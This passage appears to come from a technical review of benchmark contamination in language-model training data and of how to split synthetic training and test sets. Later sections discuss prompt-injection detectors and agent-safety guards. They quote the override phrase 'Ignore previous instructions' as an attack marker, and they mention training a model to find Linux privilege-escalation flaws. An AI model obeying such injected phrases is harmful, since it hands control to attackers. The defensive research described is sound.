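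Yang and colleagues also found test content in public training sets. CodeAlpaca contained reworded versions of 21 HumanEval exercises, or 12.8% of the benchmark, and MathInstruct contained 769 of the 5,000 MATH test questions. For CodeAlpaca, they examined only the most similar training item for each exercise, so they may have missed some reworded versions.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

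Spiesberger and colleagues ran a much larger search. They chose Olmo 3 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. They computed embeddings for 1% of the text from its initial training and all the data from its later training, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, they took the closest matches from each of five datasets and had Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 of them. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs Flash had flagged.

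They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems in a Codeforces test set. They then measured how many of the duplicates the standard methods would have removed:

| Method | Codeforces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's check for 50 shared characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram check | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
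| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The methods might do better on raw data, because Olmo's developers had already filtered theirs, which probably removed some of the easiest duplicates to find.

The search also found that one of the reinforcement learning datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark for which the developers had reported a score. They have since corrected the error.

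Spiesberger and colleagues describe their duplicate counts as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false positives can inflate the counts, since a single accepted pair is enough to count a test item as duplicated. The first judge accepted 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand. If such errors were independent, 100 unrelated pairs would have a 99% chance of producing at least one false duplicate. The second judge must reduce this risk, but the researchers don't report by how much.

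A stricter count, using only the closest match for each test item, gives about 90% for MBPP and 28% for Codeforces. Nearly all of MBPP has duplicates by either count, but the Codeforces figure depends heavily on how many matches the researchers checked for each item. However, the judge accepted none of the unrelated Codeforces pairs in the hand-labelled sample as duplicates.

The amount of test content found also depends on what counts as a match. Of the confirmed pairs, 63.2% for Codeforces and 42.9% for MBPP had different problem statements and shared only the algorithm. Copies, paraphrases and translations made up about 27% and 30%, respectively. In one MBPP pair, the test item asks for the largest excess of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training item asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both if the solver counts each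 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, but thinking of that step is arguably what makes the test item difficult.

A duplicate can also come with a wrong solution. In a reworded Codeforces problem in the training data, the solver must find how many cakes Alice can eat if Bob tries to stop her. For five cakes of different tastiness, the correct answer is 3, but the supplied program returns 2.

### Training on duplicates

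Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half to find out how training on duplicates of test items affects scores. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original items from both halves. One benchmark was MuSR, here a set of 250 murder mysteries that its creators generated from outlines of the clues. Each MuSR duplicate tells a new story but needs the same reasoning and has the same answer as the original. The last two columns show scores on a control benchmark meant to test a related ability.

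| Benchmark | Before | Duplicated half | Other half | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the score rose by almost 22 points on mysteries that had no duplicates in the training data, while the control score hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. The student learned something that helps across the whole benchmark but not outside it.

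The effect varied widely between benchmarks. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and puzzles that were also shuffled and moved to new subjects lowered the score by more than 8 points on both halves. Exact copies of MBPP items raised the score by 16.6 points on the duplicated half and 2.4 on the other half. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points, respectively. With about 210 items in each half, the difference between 2.4 and 7.2 on the other half could be chance.

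A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. Of the 0.1% of Olmo data that most closely matched an MBPP item, about 40% were duplicates of that item, which is about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). The researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. The table shows scores on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes over the data.

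| Student | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised the scores of all three students by 10 to 11 points, about as much as exact copies did or more. A developer who removes only exact copies could therefore leave much of the problem in place. The Olmo result is the least certain of the three, because duplicates had made no difference to Olmo's score after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the student trained without duplicates got worse.

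The rate is realistic for MBPP but not for MuSR, which had no duplicates in the Olmo data. It may also be too high. If each of the 257 items in MBPP's test set had 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples, about one in ten training examples would duplicate an MBPP item, unless many examples duplicate several items.

### Is the gain really shallow?

The evidence that duplicates raise scores on unseen items of the same benchmark is fairly good for MuSR. The evidence that the gain is limited to the same benchmark is much weaker, because two of the three controls are poor. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control for MuSR, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may be too hard for the model to show an improvement in the skill it measures. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The best-matched control is HumanEval, which tests short Python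 programs as MBPP does, and the score on it rose by 11.7 points, more than on MBPP itself.

The MuSR gain might not require test content either. The student did equally well on both halves, so it probably learned how to solve this kind of mystery rather than the answers to particular ones. The teacher also mattered, since in a shorter run students trained on worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86% to 87%, while those trained on solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 81% to 83%. New mysteries from the same generator, based on none of the test items, might have helped just as much, but the paper has no such comparison. Training on the Olmo texts most similar to MuSR gave little or no gain, but none of those texts was a MuSR-style problem, so this result doesn't show whether the MuSR gain came from duplicated test items or from ordinary practice on similar problems.

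All the student models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the effect could be larger or smaller in frontier models. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that progress on benchmarks is an illusion. They also note that they could search Olmo's data only because it is open, so it would be unfair to assume that the data is unusually contaminated.

### What developers check now

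Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine published descriptions of models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method described in any detail compares text. Only the Gemini 2.5 description mentions a check for meaning, and it does not explain how the check works.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses n-gram overlap and embeddings to find suspicious pairs, then has a judge model classify each as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer, a leaked method or only similar in style. NVIDIA tested the judge on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations. The judge caught 87.5% of these for one benchmark and 79.1% for the other, and flagged only one of a similar number of harmless items. The procedure removed 20,671 items from the real data. These were only about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 6.0% of the questions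 in 30 benchmarks.

*K2-Horizon* used text matching alone, and acknowledges that this will not find paraphrases or translations. It found the highest contamination rates in two collections written largely by another model, gpt-oss-120b. These rates were still very low (0.026% and 0.017% of documents), but they exclude any test content that gpt-oss-120b had thoroughly reworded.

People without access to the training data must rely on indirect tests. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model rewrite 100 test questions, leaving out some details and adding irrelevant ones. Another copy then answered from the rewritten versions alone. Several models sometimes scored higher this way than with a full restatement of the question. The researchers attribute this to memories of the test, but the copies that rewrote a question may also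 have worked out part of the answer and passed it on.

### Contamination or practice

Students normally prepare for tests by solving similar problems, so it is not obvious where contamination begins. Yang and colleagues found a training question with the same structure as a GSM8K test question, and left open whether this counts as contamination. In the test question, Emil will be half his father's age and twice his brother's when he turns 24. In the training question, Diane will be half one person's age and twice another's when she turns 30.

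Developers differ on what counts as test content in training data. *IronLLM* (2026), about small models for robots and other devices, counts a training item only if it matches a test item in both its meaning and what it tests, which excludes independently written questions that are merely related. NVIDIA's categories are broader because they include leaked methods. Spiesberger's definition is broader still, which helps explain why that search found duplicates for most of the test items while NVIDIA's found matches for 6.0%. The projects also examined different data and benchmarks, so the figures are not directly comparable.

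Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers may want their models to have practised every common task, since a model that has practised a task is useful whether or not it could have done it without practice. They accept this, but reply that developers should then disclose that the test no longer measures performance on unfamiliar problems.

Whether training on tasks similar to the test undermines the score depends on what the developer claims. Suppose a student model trains on thousands of flight bookings and then does well on similar ones. The score supports the claim that it can handle bookings of this kind, provided real customers ask for much the same things, but not the claim that it could learn to use an unfamiliar booking system. If the training data also included the correct bookings for the test customers, the score would support neither claim.

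## Separating training and test sets that share a generator

A test can still be too easy after a developer removes every copy and paraphrase of it from the training data. In a same-pipeline test, one generator writes both the training and test sets, so they share templates, tool styles, answer patterns and unintended regularities. For example, if GPT-4o always lists the cheapest flight first, a student model that always books the first flight will pass both the training and test tasks that ask for the cheapest one.

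Developers often make a test set by generating one large set of tasks and holding some out at random. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) warns that random splits can overestimate performance. One reason, according to *SerenAI* (2026), is that the same templates appear in both the training and test sets.

### Twenty templates and fifty sets of values

Suppose a generator writes 20 templates for airline requests and 50 sets of values, each with a different customer, route and date. Combining every template with every set gives 1,000 tasks. Here are two from the same template:

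```
Book Maria Lopez on the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Denver on 3 May.
Book James Chen on the cheapest direct flight from Austin to Seattle on 20 June.
```

The developer holds out 200 tasks at random. The chance that any template is missing from the training or test set is about 1 in 5,000. A student that has learned 20 procedures can therefore solve the whole test, and its score doesn't measure how it would handle a 21st. Yet these two tasks share at most six words in a row, "on the cheapest direct flight from". If the other templates arrange the details differently, a check for shared runs of ten or thirteen words finds no overlap.

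The developer could instead hold out 10 sets of values or 4 whole templates, either of which would also give 200 test tasks. Holding out both is stricter, but it leaves only 640 tasks for training and 40 for testing. The developer has to discard the other 320 because they combine training templates with held-out values, or held-out templates with training values. The 40 test tasks also come from only four templates. If the student either masters a template or fails it completely, its score can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which is a very rough estimate of how it would do on other new templates.

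*FormStruct-Bench* (2026) tests how well models read the structure of forms. Its 1,100 test documents come from 11 templates, none of which appear in training. The test has no government and immigration forms, which make up 26.53% of the training templates, and no business forms, which make up 16.33%. The test forms have four to six regions each, while the training forms have one to eight. The score therefore applies only to the kinds of form in the test.

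### What a high score supports

Each row of this table describes a stricter split than the one above it.

| What is new in the test | Airline example | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | New combinations of familiar templates, customers and routes | The student can do the kinds of task it practised |
| Values | Customers, cities and dates absent from training | It reads these details from the request instead of recalling them |
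| Templates or tools | A seat-change tool absent from training | It can handle new kinds of task from this generator |
| Generator | Tasks written by another company's model | It does not rely on habits peculiar to the first generator |
| Authors and design | A benchmark that people wrote independently | Its skill carries over to tasks designed outside the pipeline |

Using a different random seed for the test set (the first row) is sometimes enough. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) gives a model 8 examples of a hidden function's inputs and outputs and has it write a program that reproduces the function. The 15 test examples come from the same generator with a different seed, and the researchers remove repeated inputs where they can. This split is weak, but it suits the claim that the program works on other inputs to the same function.

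Items that differ only in wording should stay on the same side of the training/test split. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) uses several continuations of the same situation and keeps them all on one side, because they share a pattern that would leak into the test set even if the prompts differed. In the airline example, two differently worded tasks about the same reservation should stay together for the same reason.

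Reusing training templates in a test can also exaggerate the benefit of a training method. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on many prompt templates with models trained on one template per dataset. The many-template models led by more when the test reused their training templates, most of which the single-template models had never seen. The researchers attribute much of this lead to template coverage and consider a test with new tasks and templates more informative.

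*DriftNet* (2026) trains a detector for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The dataset of 12,536 trajectories comes with two splits, and the researchers chose the one in which no task template appears in more than one part, because the detector might otherwise succeed by recognizing the task. The parts may still share attack wording, though, which a detector could also learn.

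A developer can also use several rows at once. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) used 28,880 examples to train models to translate engineering requirements into formal logic. They tested the models on a random split, a split with held-out scenarios, and about 200 requirements that people wrote without the templates. Comparing a model's scores on the three tests can show where its performance starts to fall.

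It is cleanest to separate training and test data before generating any text. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), about classifying legal communications, first divides the templates, key phrases and fictional organizations into four groups, and allows no paraphrases across groups. The researchers also train a simple classifier on surface features such as length. If it predicts the correct labels better than chance, the data contains a shortcut. They plant known shortcuts to check that the classifier can detect them. The classifier covers only the features they thought to include, so it could still miss an unexpected pattern in the generator's output.

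### What overlap checks leave out

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained Tri-Guard, a model that reviews an agent's plan before the agent acts. They collected 5,288 training tasks from existing safety benchmarks, rewrote them with GPT-5.4, and tested the trained model on two other benchmarks, ASB and AgentHarm. They compared the training text with six groups of test tasks and tool descriptions and found no shared runs of 10 words. They conclude that the test results reflect generalization rather than memorization.

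The check is good evidence that the training data contains no long copied passages, but much weaker evidence that it contains no paraphrases. The six groups also leave out the phrases that introduce an attack in the ASB tests, such as "Ignore previous instructions". The training attacks used templates from a third benchmark, InjecAgent. If those templates contain similar phrases, Tri-Guard may partly be recognizing the phrases instead of the danger.

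Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, protect agents by withholding tools that could lead to harm. They measured overlap as

R_N = 100% × Σ_x |G_N(x) ∩ S_N| / Σ_x |G_N(x)|

where G_N(x) is the collection of N-word runs in the test instruction x, and S_N is the set of N-word runs in the training data. For the benchmark ToolEmu, the rate was 1.45% for runs of 7 words and 0.00% for runs of 13. The matches were therefore short phrases rather than whole instructions. For the two flight bookings above, R_7 would be zero, although they come from the same template.

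The formula also covers only the instructions. Wang and colleagues built part of their training data with the tools of ToolEmu and AgentHarm, which are two of their three main tests. High scores on those two benchmarks are evidence that SafeMCP can handle new requests involving familiar tools. A further test on Agent-SafetyBench, which was not used in training, is better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar environments. The average safety score on that test was 77.6% with SafeMCP and 31.2% without any defence.

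### Disjoint parameter pools

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a small Qwen3 model to find Linux misconfigurations that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Ten programs, rather than a language model, generated the practice machines, and each program covered one kind of weakness. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, supplied trajectories for the first stage of training.

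The researchers drew the training and holdout test values from separate pools. For one kind of weakness, training used 24 Linux programs and the holdout used 3 others. Usernames, passwords and file names were also separate, and a later audit found no overlap.

This split was strict enough to expose overfitting. For each of the four reward designs, holdout success was between 87% and 90% at the selected point in training, but fell to between 75% and 87% by the end, while success on the training machines stayed high. A random split could easily have hidden the decline, because the same values would have appeared in both the training and test sets.

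But separate pools can't show whether the student depends on something the generators never vary, such as the way they set up each weakness. To test for this, Normann and colleagues used an existing benchmark of 12 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The final model succeeded within 20 rounds in 93.3% of attempts, slightly more than its 90% on the holdout. The 90% may be a little high because the researchers used the holdout, but not the benchmark, to choose among many versions of the model.

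The benchmark is not entirely independent, however. Two of the researchers had helped to create it, and the team chose the ten kinds of practice machine to cover most of the weaknesses in it. The results depend heavily on that coverage:

| Benchmark scenarios | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Ten with a kind of weakness seen in training | 100 of 100 |
| One with no close match, which the untrained model already solved | 10 of 10 |
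| One with a kind of weakness withheld from training | 2 of 10 |

The model would have scored 60% if half the scenarios had been as hard for it as the withheld one and the other half as easy as the familiar ones. One withheld scenario is too few to estimate how well the model would handle unfamiliar weaknesses in general, but it is enough to show that the 93.3% score doesn't measure this.

### Changing the tools after training

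Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what students learn from a fixed synthetic environment. They built a database of places in Beijing, replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings, and wrote 12 tools for looking up places, distances and ticket prices. A program sampled sequences of tool calls, and a language model turned them into questions. The 6,050 training questions and 880 test questions draw on separate parts of the database but have the same tools and the same mix of sequence lengths.

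The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another with reinforcement learning (RL), then changed the test conditions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Each single-tool row gives the average over three tools, which the researchers altered one at a time.

| Test condition | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
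| Irrelevant text added to the question | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| One tool renamed with a random code | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| One tool returns an error | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| One tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Medical domain, same structure | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Tool dependencies reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

RL held up better than SFT in most conditions, though not when the question contained irrelevant text. Every medical tool had an exact counterpart in the original set, so RL's score in the medical domain is less impressive as transfer than it looks. Reversing the dependencies was much more damaging. For example, where a training tool turned a phone number into a name, the reversed version had one that turned a name into a phone number. The trained students kept about 48% of their original scores, which fits Lv and colleagues' conclusion that both had learned a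 fixed order of actions. But the reversed tasks may also be harder in themselves, since the untrained model kept only 69% of its score.

Both trained students still did better than the untrained model in every row, so what they learned was of some use outside the original setting. Earlier in training, however, the SFT student did worse than the untrained model when dependencies were reversed. After 400 and 600 steps, it scored only 13% to 15% on that test, compared with 81% to 82% on the unchanged one. By 800 steps, its reversed score had jumped to 39.7%, while its score on the unchanged test was almost the same. A developer looking only at the same-pipeline test would have seen no important difference between these versions.

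When a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed, the SFT student admitted in only 0.2% of cases that it could not answer, compared with 12.2% for the untrained model. Adding altered trajectories to the training data raised the student's rate to 99.6%. However, the added data included the same general kind of unrecoverable error, so the student had practised what the test measured.

The researchers also replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service and saw similar patterns. Artificial tool outputs are therefore unlikely to have caused the failures. But they retrained both students on data from the real service, so the experiment does not show how a student trained only in the synthetic environment would perform in a real one.

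### Explaining a gap between two tests

The student models trained by Ye, Jiang and colleagues gained 16.1 points on a test from the same pipeline as their training data and 9.6 on τ-bench. τ-bench also requires skills that the training did not cover, such as following a company's policy over a long conversation. The difference between the two gains therefore can't all be attributed to artefacts shared by the training and test sets, such as tools that accept only the question's exact wording.

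The two tests may also differ in difficulty, and that alone can change the size of a gain in percentage points. Going from 25% to 50% triples the odds of success, and so does going from 5% to about 14%, although the first gain is 25 points and the second is about 9.

A missing skill can look like a failure to generalize. Normann and colleagues suggest that their model failed the withheld scenario because it knew too little about Docker, the software involved. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model that had not received their training, solved it in all ten attempts. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* warns that a lower score on a Chinese version of a test may reflect weak Chinese. Replacing the words with random symbols is a cleaner change because the underlying task stays the same.

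A developer can adapt the two-generator comparison for self-bias to separate these explanations. The developer first writes a few hundred specifications, each fixing the goal, the tools and the correct final state. Generators A and B each write a training set from one group of specifications and a test from another. The developer then trains two copies of the same base model, one on each training set, and gives both students both tests. If s(A, B) is the score of the student trained on A's data when it takes B's test, the effect of shared artefacts is

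E = [s(A, A) − s(A, B)] − [s(B, A) − s(B, B)]

The table shows two made-up outcomes.

| Outcome | Student | A's test | B's test | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared artefacts | Trained on A's data | 80% | 60% | 30 points |
| | Trained on B's data | 60% | 70% | |
| Harder test | Trained on A's data | 80% | 60% | 0 points |
| | Trained on B's data | 75% | 55% | |

The first student has the same scores in both outcomes, so its 20-point gap can't distinguish them. In the first outcome, each student does better on the test from its own generator. In the second, both students score 20 points lower on B's test, so the gap doesn't depend on which generator wrote the training data. Both tests follow the same specifications, so a difference in the required skill is unlikely to explain the gaps in either outcome.

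To measure the effect of a new skill, the developer adds specifications that require something absent from training, such as refusing a booking that breaks the airline's policy. Both generators also write tasks from these specifications. The developer also needs comparison models that scored about as well as the students on the original tests but did not train on either generator's data. If their scores fall as much as the students' do, the new tasks are probably just harder. If only the students' scores fall, the training probably taught a narrower skill than the original tests suggested.

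The two generators may share habits, so humans should write a third version of at least some of the tasks. The developer should also train each student several times and test it at more than one point in training. In Lv and colleagues' study, 200 more training steps changed the SFT student's score on the reversed tasks enough to hide or mimic the effect this experiment is meant to measure.
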